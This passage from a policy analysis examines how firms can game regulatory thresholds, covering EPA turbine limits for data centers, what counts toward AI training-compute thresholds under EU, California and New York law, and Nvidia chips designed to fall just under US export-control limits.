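An owner can also game a limit by changing the conditions that decide which limit applies. Turbines that burn oil or other fuels get a looser standard than those that burn natural gas. For a medium turbine that runs less than 45% of the time, the limit is 74 ppm with other fuels and 25 ppm with natural gas. EPA asked whether burning any amount of another fuel should qualify a turbine for the looser limit. Several companies supported this, saying that emissions can jump while a turbine changes fuel.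 They doubted that anyone would burn oil just to get a higher limit, since operators reduce output to switch fuels and the turbine becomes less efficient.

EPA found the second point believable but kept the existing threshold, under which the looser limit applies only when at least half the heat comes from other fuels. Below that share, the limit is a weighted average. A turbine that gets 1% of its heat from oil has a limit of about 25.5 ppm, compared with 74 ppm under the alternative, so burning a little oil barely loosens the limit. At 25% oil, the limit is about 37 ppm. The limit still jumps from about 49 ppm to 74 ppm at the halfway point, but the owner has to burn a lot of oil to reach it.

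EPA's method of counting time still leaves a gap. If the turbine passes the halfway point for a single minute at full load, the looser limit applies to the whole hour. EPA itself gave this example and called it an extreme situation.

EPA accepted a similar risk for turbines running below 70% of capacity, which have limits of 96 or 150 ppm because their combustion controls work less well. Turbine owners told EPA that running them that way for long is rarely profitable. This may be less true of a data center, which might keep more turbines running than it needs so that one can fail without cutting the power.

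The threshold for those part-load limits also moved by accident. The old dividing line between small and large turbines was 30 megawatts of output. EPA replaced it with 300 million British thermal units of heat an hour, believing the two were equivalent. After the American Petroleum Institute, an oil and gas industry group, petitioned EPA about the change, EPA conceded in its July correction that the two lines didn't match for every turbine and went back to 30 megawatts.

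### Adding turbines together

Besides time limits, a site with dozens of turbines needs limits on quantity, and the permit rules have had safeguards for this for decades. They treat all the polluting equipment on contiguous or adjacent land, in the same industry and under common control, as one source. Frantz Ward's *EPA Moving to Regulate Data Center Turbines as “Mobile Sources”* (2026), a law firm's overview, warns developers that regulators may combine units that share an owner, stand close together and depend on one another. The rules also count a plant's potential to emit rather than its actual emissions, and only an enforceable limit can lower that figure. A company therefore can't stay below the 250-ton threshold just by promising to run its turbines less.

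EPA's figures allow a rough estimate of how small a plant must be to stay under 250 tons a year. A limit of 25 ppm equals 0.092 pounds of nitrogen oxides per million British thermal units of heat, and a turbine needs about ten million British thermal units an hour for each megawatt. That is about 4 tons a year per megawatt, so a plant of temporary turbines that just meet the limit would reach 250 tons at about 62 megawatts. The first 27 turbines at Southaven can generate eight times that much power.

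A company can lower a plant's potential to emit by accepting a binding permit limit, which makes the plant a "synthetic minor" source. A 500-megawatt plant emitting 4 tons of nitrogen oxides per megawatt could release 2,000 tons a year. To stay under 250 tons, the company could agree to run the plant for less than an eighth of the year, or about 1,100 hours. That limit suits backup generators but not a data center's main power supply. The company could instead fit catalytic controls that remove 90% of the nitrogen oxides and accept a matching limit, which would cut the total to about 200 tons.

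Synthetic minor status is a legal way to avoid the heavier permit. A company that keeps to its limit isn't gaming the rule, because its pollution really does fall. The arrangement seems reasonable for a single plant but works less well when many plants in the same area use it. CleanTechnica's *EPA Proposes Air Pollution Exemption "Deal" for Data Centers* (2026) cites a Sierra Club count of 10,500 diesel generators at data centers concentrated in Northern Virginia. Amazon's minor-source permits there would allow 4,200 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, about as much as a mid-sized coal plant. Backup generators seldom run, so actual emissions are probably far lower. Still, regulators who review permits one site at a time can miss a regional total of that size.

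EPA's January rule also exempts turbines that are not part of a major source from the federal operating permit. EPA suggested that states could issue one general permit for small sites with temporary turbines. It has since proposed letting states tailor public comment on minor permits, which Ohio's regulator supports, according to S&P Global.

### EPA's plans to loosen the rules

While EPA was tightening the definition of "temporary", it was also trying to make the stationary rules apply less often. On May 11, 2026, EPA (2026) proposed letting companies build parts of a plant that emit nothing, such as certain cement pads, wiring and piping, before they have a major-source permit. E&E News' *EPA plan would let work start on data centers, power plants* traces the idea to 2020 draft guidance that EPA never finished and a fall 2025 letter that allowed early work on a semiconductor factory in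 Arizona.

Sidley's *EPA Proposal Could Reduce New Source Review-Related Delays for Major Construction Projects* (2026) reports that a company that builds early "assumes the risk" that it never gets a permit. The company is the right party to bear that loss, but regulators may find it harder to refuse a permit once the foundations are in. The proposal would still require a permit to install or run a turbine, but it would weaken arguments like the NAACP's that concrete slabs and gas lines already count as construction.

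Comments closed on June 29, and the proposal has no legal force until EPA makes it final. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, a final rule would take effect immediately only where EPA runs the permit program or where a state has adopted the federal regulations. Other states would have to wait for further steps.

EPA may also reclassify turbines, which would change much more. According to Collins and Boudreau (2026), in *'Mobile' Sources For On-Site Generation May Be A Risky Bet*, EPA's air chief, Aaron Szabo, told state regulators on March 31 that the agency was considering treating large on-site generators at data centers as mobile sources. In September John Walke of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, said senior EPA officials had told the group that a proposal was underway. Axios' *Trump moves to ease environmental rules for data centers* (2026) quotes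 him as saying it was "driven squarely by concern for data centers." EPA does not appear to have published a proposal by early December.

The January rule stands for now. EPA denied most of the environmental groups' requests to reconsider it in a notice dated December 4, according to Headwaters Wire's *EPA denies one petition, partially denies another on turbine emission standards* (2026). EPA reopened three points, including the operating-permit exemption for minor sources, but it did not reopen the temporary category or the conditional exclusion.

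If EPA writes nonroad standards for turbines, data centers may gain less than they expect. A certified turbine would still face the 12-month limit on nonroad engines, and any replacement would count toward the same 12 months. A company could run turbines without a site permit for a year, but after that they would count as stationary. To allow longer use without a site permit, EPA would also have to rewrite the time limit or the replacement clause.

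## What counts toward a training-compute threshold, and what is left out?

Developers build a model in stages, so lawmakers who set a training-compute threshold must decide which stages to count, much as air regulators must decide which turbines on a site to add together. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word or word fragment across an enormous collection of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the model to produce more attempts like those that scored well.

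Suppose a developer spends 8 × 10^25 operations on pre-training, 1.5 × 10^25 on fine-tuning and 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. The pre-training alone would occupy about 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors for three months at half their top speed. Several of the rules below draw their line at 10^26 operations, and the stages add up like this:

| Stages counted | Total | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
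| Pre-training only | 8 × 10^25 | no |
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | 9.5 × 10^25 | no |
| Pre-training and reinforcement learning | exactly 10^26 | no, because the total must be greater than 10^26 |
| All three | 1.15 × 10^26 | yes |

The model exceeds the threshold only if every stage counts. A developer that left out either of the later stages would report a total below the threshold without misstating any number.

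### How each rule adds up the stages

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" once the "cumulative amount of computation used for its training" exceeds 10^25 operations. A recital (one of the explanatory paragraphs that open an EU law) says this total includes activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", and gives pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples. Reinforcement learning isn't on that list but clearly fits the description. The example model would exceed the limit even without counting it, since pre-training alone uses eight times the limit and fine-tuning alone would also exceed it.

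The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell providers, the companies that put models on the EU market, to generally count all computing that contributed, or will contribute, to a model's capabilities. Providers should estimate the total before the large pre-training run starts and notify the Commission within two weeks if the estimate exceeds the threshold. A provider whose estimate is lower has to keep track of the total for as long as it develops the model.

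The Commission also treats everything a provider does after the start of that run as work on the same model, though other rules apply when a different company modifies it. So in the EU a developer can't train one model in two stages and report each as a separate run. The Commission's reading goes a little further than the recital, which mentions only activities before deployment. It seems more sensible, since a developer can keep training a model after releasing it, but the guidelines aren't binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point. The Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2, 2026. This year's amendments to the Act delayed other duties but not the rules for general-purpose models, according to National Law Review.

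California's *SB 53* (2025), which National Law Review reports took effect on January 1, 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". The developer must count the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". The example model's total is therefore 1.15 × 10^26, which makes it a frontier model, although the heaviest duties also depend on the developer's revenue. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model on which it intends to use that much compute. A developer that planned to stay below the threshold is still covered if its actual total exceeds it. In Mississippi, by contrast, xAI's stated plans kept its turbines exempt.

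New York's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines the count in almost the same words, so the same operations count. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. Both states count integer and floating-point operations, so a developer can't exclude work by changing the number format. The Commission similarly tells providers to count every operation equally, whatever its precision.

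President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 was much vaguer. It required reports on "any model that was trained using a quantity of computing power" above 10^26 operations, until the Commerce Department could write a fuller definition. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, point out that it didn't mention fine-tuning. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* adds that there was no agreed standard for measuring training compute, and that published estimates usually covered only the final pre-training run. A developer could honestly have followed the usual practice, counted 8 × 10^25 for the example model and reported nothing. Another could honestly have taken "was trained" to cover everything and counted 1.15 × 10^26. President Trump revoked the order on entering office, before anyone had to settle which count was right.

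California nearly enacted a rule with a different gap. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have counted fine-tuning, but apparently only if the starting model was already above 10^26. Pistillo and Villalobos read the bill that way, which means it would not have covered the example model. SB 53 has no such condition.

### What stays out of the sum

The Commission lists items that providers may leave out, while the two states list only what must be included, so a developer has to work out whether anything else counts from the phrase "trained using a quantity of computing power".

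| Computing | EU guidelines | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | counts | counts |
| Generating private synthetic data | counts, including discarded output | not mentioned |
| Generating synthetic data that is public | left out | not mentioned |
| Training earlier models whose weights go into the new one | counts | probably counts |
| Training the larger model that a smaller one imitates | left out | not mentioned |
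| Training reward models | left out | not mentioned |
| Safety testing and failed experiments | left out | not mentioned |

Synthetic data is model-generated text or other material used to train a model. If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the Commission counts the compute for all 100, because the provider needed them to find the ten. It leaves out the compute used to generate synthetic data that anyone can download, since a provider may not be able to tell that data from other public text.

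Generating synthetic data can take a lot of compute. A 2025 article by writers from Google DeepMind and Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI development, estimates that it took about 25% as much compute as pre-training for phi-4, but describes this as an extreme case. At the same ratio, the example model would need another 2 × 10^25 operations. That model is over the states' threshold anyway, but for one that came to 9 × 10^25 without its synthetic data, the law would apply only if the extra compute counted. California's phrase "shall include" leaves unclear whether it does.

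The Commission doesn't require providers to count the compute used to train a reward model, a separate model that acts as the grader in reinforcement learning. California requires developers to count computing "for" reinforcement learning, which could easily include training the grader. If a quarter of the example's reinforcement-learning compute had gone into training a reward model, the EU total would fall to 1.1 × 10^26 while California's might stay at 1.15 × 10^26. Epoch AI thinks the Commission's omission matters because the quality of the grader largely determines what reinforcement learning can teach. OpenAI's researchers partly credited their grader for a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

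There is a good reason to leave out failed experiments and safety tests. If developers had to count the compute used in testing, a company close to the threshold would have a reason to test less.

Even when everyone agrees on what to count, the total is an estimate. The Commission accepts two methods. A provider can multiply the number of chips by the hours they ran, their top speed and the average share of that speed they achieved. For a common type of language model, it can instead multiply the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) by the number of training tokens (word fragments) and by six. With the second method, a model with 400 billion parameters and 33 trillion training tokens comes to about 8 × 10^25 operations.

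The Commission accepts any method that is, in the provider's best judgment, accurate to within 30%, as long as the provider documents its assumptions. That margin is wide enough that an estimate could put the example model, which is only 15% above 10^26, on either side of the threshold. SB 53 and the RAISE Act prescribe neither a method nor a margin of error, so two careful companies could report different compute totals for the same training.

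### Four gaps and their proposed fixes

Pistillo and Villalobos wrote before the Commission's guidelines and the two state laws existed. They identified techniques that raise a model's capability without raising its counted compute by as much, and proposed a counting fix for each. The guidelines and state laws have since closed some of these gaps.

Pistillo and Villalobos proposed counting fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the compute that went into the original model, whether in one round or several. They wanted to leave out smaller amounts because fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the pre-training compute and many people do it. At the end of 2024, Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models.

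The 15% comes from scaling laws. In the data they used, a model's error on new text is proportional to its training compute raised to the power −0.15. That error varies randomly by about 1%, so they looked for a 2% drop before concluding that a model had really improved. A 2% drop takes 0.98^(−1/0.15), or about 1.144, times the compute, an increase of 14.4% that they rounded up to 15%.

In the example model, fine-tuning is 19% of pre-training and reinforcement learning is 25%, so both would count under the 15% rule. The rule and the state laws give different totals for a model with 9 × 10^25 operations of pre-training and 1.1 × 10^25 of fine-tuning. California's wording includes both, so the total is 1.01 × 10^26 and the law applies. The 15% rule leaves out the fine-tuning, which is 12% of pre-training, so the total stays at 9 × 10^25.

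California's wording now looks like the better choice. The 15% floor assumes that an operation spent on fine-tuning improves a model about as much as one spent on pre-training. Epoch AI estimates that reasoning training, a kind of post-training that teaches a model to work through problems at length, took less than 10% of the pre-training compute for OpenAI's o1. That training made the model far better at math and science, yet the 15% rule would have counted none of it. Pistillo and Villalobos also cite an earlier method that greatly improved some results with 0.1% to 1% of the pre-training compute. Their floor does spare the thousands of people who make small adjustments to somebody else's model, but a rule can also exempt them based on who did the fine-tuning.

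Reusing an existing model can reduce the compute needed to train a new one. In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". In reinforcement learning, kickstarting and reincarnation use trained agents to speed up the training of new ones. The savings vary a lot. In one set of experiments, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute. A kickstarted agent needed about a tenth of the steps to match one trained from scratch. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate a saving of up to ten times.

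One proposal is to cover any student model whose teacher was above the threshold. Another is to lower the threshold tenfold for reused models, to 10^25 in the US and 10^24 in the EU. The European Commission adopted neither. It counts the compute used to generate private data for a student, but tells providers that they need not count the compute used to train the teacher. Epoch AI sees this as a serious blind spot, because the teacher's training largely determines what the student can learn.

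The guidelines give no reason, but there is an argument for the Commission's approach. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of its training compute, and leading developers now routinely distill smaller models because they are cheaper to run. If every student inherited its teacher's total, a model small enough for a laptop could carry the same duties as the most powerful system its developer sells. The evidence for the tenfold factor is also weak. Some of the examples behind it show only that a student had a tenth of its teacher's size or compute, and such a student may be much less capable than its teacher.

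In model expansion, a developer enlarges a trained model by adding untrained parameters and then trains the result. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this takes 20% to 76% less compute than training a model of the same size from scratch.

If regulators counted each round of training separately, two rounds could each stay below a threshold that their sum exceeds. The current texts mostly prevent this. The Commission requires providers to include the compute behind any existing weights they build into a new model, and California's "other material modifications" should also cover expansion.

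A model whose total compute really is below the threshold, but which is as capable as a model above it, is harder to deal with. Pistillo and Villalobos would lower the threshold for expanded models to 5 × 10^25 in the US and 5 × 10^24 in the EU, or to 2 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^24 to allow for the largest savings. No current law has such a discount, and one probably would not help. Algorithms keep improving in other ways too, and a law that listed a separate discount for each technique would soon be out of date.

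A developer can also use more compute when the model answers a request, for instance by having it reason for longer or make several attempts. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the efficient amount of compute per request can make up for a roughly 100-fold reduction in training compute. In math and coding, they estimate that using 100,000 to a million times the efficient amount can make up for a 1,000- to 10,000-fold reduction.

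They propose converting the extra compute per request into training compute and adding it to the total. A model trained with 10^24 operations would efficiently use about 10^11 operations per request. If its developer raised that a thousandfold, the model would count as having used 100 times more training compute, or 10^26 operations. They had two doubts about this approach. Developers might not find the increase worthwhile, since it makes every request more expensive, and regulators would have to watch hundreds of smaller models.

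The cost of longer reasoning now looks like less of an obstacle, since OpenAI built o1 around it and released the model as a product. Timing is a bigger difficulty, because customers decide how much compute to use on answers after the model is on sale, and developers can't estimate that before training starts. Epoch AI similarly notes that OpenAI's o3 did much better on a test when it could use tools, with no extra training compute. None of the three current laws counts compute at the time of use toward its threshold.

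### Does less compute still mean less capability?

These gaps matter only if a developer can use less compute without losing much capability. Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 that developers generally can't do this if the model design and training method stay the same.

The scaling figure behind the 15% rule allows a rough test of that reply. If a developer cuts its training compute tenfold, the model's error rises by about 41%, which is a large loss to accept for avoiding some paperwork. If it cuts from 1.1 × 10^26 to 10^26, the error rises by about 1.4%, which is less than Pistillo and Villalobos think anyone could reliably detect. So Heim and Koessler are right about large cuts, but their argument is weak near the threshold, where the hypothetical developers in the notch example stopped short. Stopping short there also sacrifices little safety, since the two models would be about equally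 dangerous.

The reply holds only if the training method stays the same, and that condition is now out of date. Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1-high, which it believes OpenAI made by adding reasoning training to GPT-4o. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and o1-high scored 77%. On the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, the score rose from 50% to 95%. Epoch AI says that spending the same compute on more pre-training would have changed almost nothing. This is consistent with the scaling law, under which 10% more compute lowers the error by only about 1.4%.

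R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, improved from 10% to 71% on a 2024 mathematics competition during reinforcement learning that used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training.

The comparison with o1 is imperfect because OpenAI hasn't published the compute figures, and Epoch AI isn't certain that o1 was based on GPT-4o. The high setting of o1 also uses more compute on each answer, so part of the improvement comes from inference rather than training. Both tests also favor the kind of step-by-step work that reasoning training teaches. Even so, the jumps are far too large for pre-training compute to explain.

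Epoch AI's growth figures need more caution because they date from 2025. Epoch reported that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. At those rates, reasoning training would have gone from a tenth of pre-training compute to matching it in roughly four to seven months. Its growth then had to slow, because both stages use the same chips and budget. The figures are therefore a poor guide to how compute is split in late 2026, but they show how quickly the later stages stopped being negligible.

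That undercuts Heim and Koessler's advice to count only pre-training compute. They gave three reasons: scaling laws describe pre-training, fine-tuning usually used about 1% as much compute and at most about 14% in the cases they knew, and regulators couldn't re-measure a model after every fine-tuning. R1-Zero had already passed 14%, and the EU largely avoids the re-measuring problem by having each provider track its own work. The point about scaling laws still stands, because nobody has a comparable law for the sum of all stages. An operation of reasoning training can be worth many operations of pre-training, but every current legal threshold gives them equal weight.

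Heim later co-wrote a study for the Commission's research center that reached the opposite conclusion. In *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues (2025) recommend counting by default all compute that directly updates a model's parameters, with specific exclusions. They also concede that the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened, and that they would probably have given different advice a year earlier.

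Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) is more critical of thresholds. It argues that compute is a poor guide to risk and that thresholds would encourage developers to game them. Cohere develops language models, so it has a stake in the rules. The paper points out that Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperformed Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. This is a fair warning against inferring a model's capability from its size, but it doesn't refute Heim and Koessler, because the two models came from different developers using different data and methods.

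The threshold can still work as a filter. Erben and colleagues would use compute to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any given time, not to measure how capable each one is. Epoch AI likewise expects the most capable models to keep coming from the biggest spenders.

By that standard, the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP can now catch too many ordinary models, the opposite of the problem Pistillo and Villalobos worried about, while a strong distilled model stays below it. They counted around 20 models above the threshold at the end of 2024. By April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass it in the coming months, and that the Commission hadn't committed to changing it. Providers can argue that a model over the threshold isn't among the most advanced, but they have to supply the evidence,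 and their duties continue while the Commission decides.

### Has any developer stayed under a line on purpose?

Pistillo and Villalobos treat evasion as a possibility and name no developer that has done it. Epoch AI names none either, and explains distillation, synthetic data and reasoning training by their ordinary benefits. Meta, for example, distilled its smaller Llama 4 models from a much larger one called Behemoth, and smaller models are faster and cheaper to run. Using one of these techniques therefore doesn't reveal a developer's motives. Evasion through the gaps in compute counting is so far hypothetical, unlike the cases of the declared headcounts in France and the trailers in Southaven.

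Developers have also had little reason to game the thresholds. Pistillo and Villalobos knew of no model above 10^26 at the end of 2024, so the executive order's reporting rule seems to have applied to nobody before it was revoked. The Commission could not fine anyone until August 2026, California's law is less than a year old, and New York's has not taken effect.

If companies did keep models just under a threshold, outsiders would struggle to see it. A cluster like that of French firms at 49 employees would be visible only with accurate compute totals, which companies rarely publish. Erben and colleagues noted in 2025 that, of the companies with reasoning models, only DeepSeek had given details of its training methods and compute. Epoch AI calls its own compute figures for o3 speculative. With estimates this uncertain, a cluster of models just under 10^26 would look much like one just over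 it. The Commission is better placed, because providers must estimate their compute before training and document how they did it, but a provider that concludes it is below the threshold doesn't have to submit those figures.

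## What happened when chips were designed to fall just under export limits?

No model developer is known to have deliberately kept its training compute under a legal threshold, but Nvidia has openly designed chips to stay under one. US export controls set that threshold and require a license to sell chips above it to China. In October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced that it would deny most license applications by default. A chip above the threshold therefore lost nearly all its Chinese buyers, which gave its maker good reason to design one just below it.

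### The 2022 test and the slower links

The first version of the limit, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), took effect for chips on October 21, 2022. A chip needed a license if its computing performance reached 4,800 and its links to other chips reached 600 gigabytes per second. Computing performance was the number of trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits (binary digits) in each number the chip handled, so a chip doing 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers would just reach 4,800.

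Link speed matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, and a fast chip with slow links sits idle part of the time. Nvidia's A100 does 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and multiplying 312 by 16 gives 4,992. Its links run at exactly 600 gigabytes a second. The Bureau seems to have based both limits on that chip.

Nvidia responded with the A800, an A100 with its links slowed to 400 gigabytes a second. It also slowed the links of the newer H100 from 900 gigabytes a second to 400 and sold the result as the H800. The H800 kept the H100's performance figure of about 15,800, more than three times the limit, but it needed no license because the rule covered only chips that met both the performance and link-speed conditions. Nvidia could therefore reduce only the link speed, which affected its customers least.

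A rough calculation suggests that the A800 and H800 lost little training speed. If a group of A100s spends 80% of its training time computing and 20% exchanging data, A800s would take one and a half times as long to exchange the data, making the whole job 10% longer. With the same split, replacing H100s with H800s would make the exchanges 2.25 times as long and the job 25% longer. The real split varies with the model and the skill of the engineers.

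The 2022 rule also covered chips that buyers could program to reach 600 gigabytes a second, so a limit that customers could switch off would not have exempted a chip. When the A800 appeared in November 2022, Nvidia said the chip met the government's "clear test for reduced export control" and that nobody could program it to exceed the limit.

### Performance density

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) removed the link-speed condition. The Bureau had learned that some chips outside the 2022 line offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". The new test, in force from November 17, 2023, uses two quantities:

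- Total processing performance (TPP) = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length
- Performance density = TPP ÷ die area in square millimeters

MacTOPS is the number of trillions of multiply-and-add steps the chip can do each second. The 2 is there because each step counts as two operations. The die is the piece of silicon that holds the circuits, and the area includes only dies made with modern, non-flat transistors. For a data-center chip, the two quantities together decide what an exporter must do:

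| Chip's TPP | Prior notice needed if density is at least | License needed if density is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1,600 | never | never |
| 1,600 to 2,399 | 3.2 | 5.92 |
| 2,400 to 4,799 | 1.6 | 5.92 |
| 4,800 or more | not available | any density |

An exporter in the notice column tells the Bureau about a planned sale to China and waits 25 days, during which officials can object.

The density test stops customers from buying many small chips instead of a few large ones. Suppose a chipmaker cut an A100 into three equal parts. Each would have a TPP of 1,664, far below 4,800, but its density would stay at about 6.0, so it would still need a license. Cutting the chip into four would lower each part's TPP to 1,248, and none would need a license. This loophole is theoretical, and a buyer who used it would have to connect four times as many chips.

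Administration officials said the density threshold would capture the A800 and H800, according to Export Compliance Daily. Both chips do exceed it, but they also exceed the old performance threshold of 4,800, which was enough to capture them once the Bureau stopped counting link speed.

The redraft also made it harder to lower a chip's score by counting its operations differently. Companies had complained that the industry had no agreed meaning for "operations", so the Bureau defined the calculation more tightly. Exporters must use the highest speed the manufacturer advertises, and if a chip scores differently with different number formats, the highest score counts.

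Relabelling a chip as part of something else doesn't avoid the controls either. A computer that contains a controlled chip is controlled too, and the Bureau refused a request to exempt computers with only one such chip, because exporters could then use them to get around the chip rule. The Bureau also added matching entries to nine other product categories, such as equipment with encryption functions, so that powerful chips in those categories would still be controlled.

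### The H20 and the RTX 4090 D

Nvidia's next data-center chip for China, the H20, has a TPP of about 2,368 and a density of 2.9. It has the same die area as the H100 but 85% less computing performance. At a TPP of 2,400, the density that triggers a notice to the Bureau drops from 3.2 to 1.6, so a slightly faster H20 would have needed one. The H20's TPP is 1.3% below that threshold, so Nvidia could sell it without notifying the Bureau. Since link speed no longer counted, Nvidia gave the H20 the H100's full link speed of 900 gigabytes a second.

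The RTX 4090 D relied on a different part of the rule, which exempts chips not designed or marketed for data centers if their TPP is below 4,800. The Bureau added this exemption so that the new density test would not cover ordinary consumer chips as they improved. Nvidia's top gaming card, the RTX 4090, had a TPP of about 5,285. The "D" version had 11% fewer processing cores and a TPP of about 4,707.

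Nvidia's RTX 4090D has a performance density of 7.7, which would have required a license for a data-center chip, so it avoids the requirement mainly because it is classed as a gaming card. That classification depends on how the maker designs and advertises the card, and a buyer can still put gaming cards in a server. The cap of 4,800 on total processing performance limits how much a maker can gain from calling a data-center chip a gaming card.

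The chip figures in the table are widely reported specifications, with TPP and density worked out from the 2023 formulas.

| Chip | TPP | Link speed (gigabytes a second) | Density | Position against the line in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | over both 2022 limits |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | under the 2022 link limit of 600 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 19.4 | over both 2022 limits |
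| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 19.4 | under the 2022 link limit of 600 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | under the 2023 notice limits of 2,400 TPP and 3.2 density |
| RTX 4090 | 5,285 | no dedicated link | 8.7 | over the 2023 limit of 4,800 for gaming chips |
| RTX 4090 D | 4,707 | no dedicated link | 7.7 | under the 2023 limit of 4,800 for gaming chips |

### How useful were the compliant chips?

The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported training V3, a leading model released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s in about two months. Its engineers worked hard to reduce the traffic between chips. The same team might have finished sooner or with less effort on H100s, which have faster links, but the result supports the Bureau's view that the 2022 threshold allowed exports of chips nearly as useful for training as the ones it blocked.

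The H20 is much worse than the H100 for training. Matching the raw computing performance of one H100 takes almost seven H20s, which need more power, space and connections. So the 2023 redraft reduced the main risk it was written to address.

Memory speed can matter more than computing performance for inference, which means running a finished model, because the chip has to read roughly the whole model from memory to write each word or word fragment. The H20's memory delivers about 4,000 gigabytes a second, compared with about 3,350 for the H100. With a model that fills 70 gigabytes, the H20 could produce at most 57 word fragments a second for a single user, and the H100 at most 48. The H20's lead shrinks or disappears when a chip serves many users at once, because computing performance then becomes the bottleneck.

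By early 2025, AI companies increasingly coveted the H20 because it supports inference (OPB, 2025). Verdict (2025), citing Bloomberg, described it as suited to inference but weaker than Nvidia's best chips at training. Training and inference also overlap more than they once did. For example, the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning are inference. A chip limited for training in the 2022 sense can therefore still do a good part of the newer kind of training.

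After each version of the rule, Nvidia designed chips that stayed under the limits but kept the features the limits didn't cover. The A800 and H800 had slow chip-to-chip links but full computing performance. When the Bureau limited computing performance and dropped the test for link speed, Nvidia built a chip with fast links, fast memory and low computing performance.

### Letters that name a product

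The government can also notify a single company by letter that a particular product now needs a license. In August 2022, before it had any general rule, it told Nvidia that the A100 and the forthcoming H100 needed licenses for export to China, as would any future Nvidia chip that roughly matched the A100 in both performance and link speed. The October rule published much the same test and applied it to every company.

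On April 9, 2025, the government sent Nvidia another such notice, this time covering the H20 and any other chip that achieved the H20's "memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof", according to a company filing (Nvidia, 2025). Officials justified the requirement by saying that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. AMD faced the same requirement for its MI308 chip, according to Fortune (2025).

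The notice thus brought back link speed as a criterion, which the Bureau had dropped in 2023, and added memory speed, which neither published test had counted. Nvidia therefore couldn't comply through the obvious next redesign, which was to cut computing performance again while keeping the H20's links and memory. Speaking of the chip generation that includes the H100 and H20, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said "We cannot reduce Hopper further to comply", according to The Decoder (2025).

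A notice like this is quick, and companies can't design a chip to fall just under a limit they haven't seen. The main objection is that they can't prepare for the limit either. Nvidia had built and stocked a product that was legal under the published rule, and it took a $4.5 billion charge on unsold chips and purchase commitments (Nvidia, 2025).

### Compliance or evasion?

Nvidia says it followed published limits, which is literally true of all four chips, and it did not hide anything. The Bureau could have restricted all data-center chips, but it set numerical limits instead and said it wanted controls as focused as possible so that ordinary trade could continue. It also consulted its industry advisory committees at length before writing the 2023 limits. A company that sells a chip below such a limit is arguably doing what the Bureau invited companies to do.

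Huang also argues that the controls harm the country they are meant to protect. According to Fierce Sensors, he told investors that half of the world's AI researchers are in China and that Chinese AI "moves on with or without US chips". On this view, Chinese developers who can't buy from Nvidia will build on Chinese chips that the United States can't control. Nvidia had billions of dollars at stake, but this is still a serious objection to the policy, though it has little bearing on whether the A800 kept to the purpose of the 2022 rule.

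Officials saw the redesigned chips as workarounds. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, said in December 2023 that if a company redesigned a chip around a cut-off in a way that let China do AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day." The government did not act on that warning for 16 months. In December 2024 it restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that makes the H20 good at inference, but did not restrict the H20. Senators complained about this in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025). Nvidia could reasonably have concluded that the published threshold was still the real limit.

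The A800 and H800 fit the definition of gaming well, because they came in under the limits while keeping nearly all the training ability that the Bureau wanted to restrict. The H20 is a mixed case. Its training performance fell a lot, which looks like real compliance with a rule about training, but its value for inference stayed high. The RTX 4090 D gave up only about a tenth of the 4090's performance, but it was a consumer product and not the Bureau's main concern.

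### Redrafting time and stockpiles

The 2022 threshold was in force for about a year before the Bureau replaced it. Nvidia had needed only weeks to offer the A800, partly because it had learned the likely test from the August letter. Some of the Bureau's delay came from consultation. The Bureau extended the comment period on the first rule past its original deadline in December 2022, and officials then had to answer 43 submissions on 78 topics. The H20 workaround lasted longer, almost 17 months from the start of the 2023 rule to the April notice.

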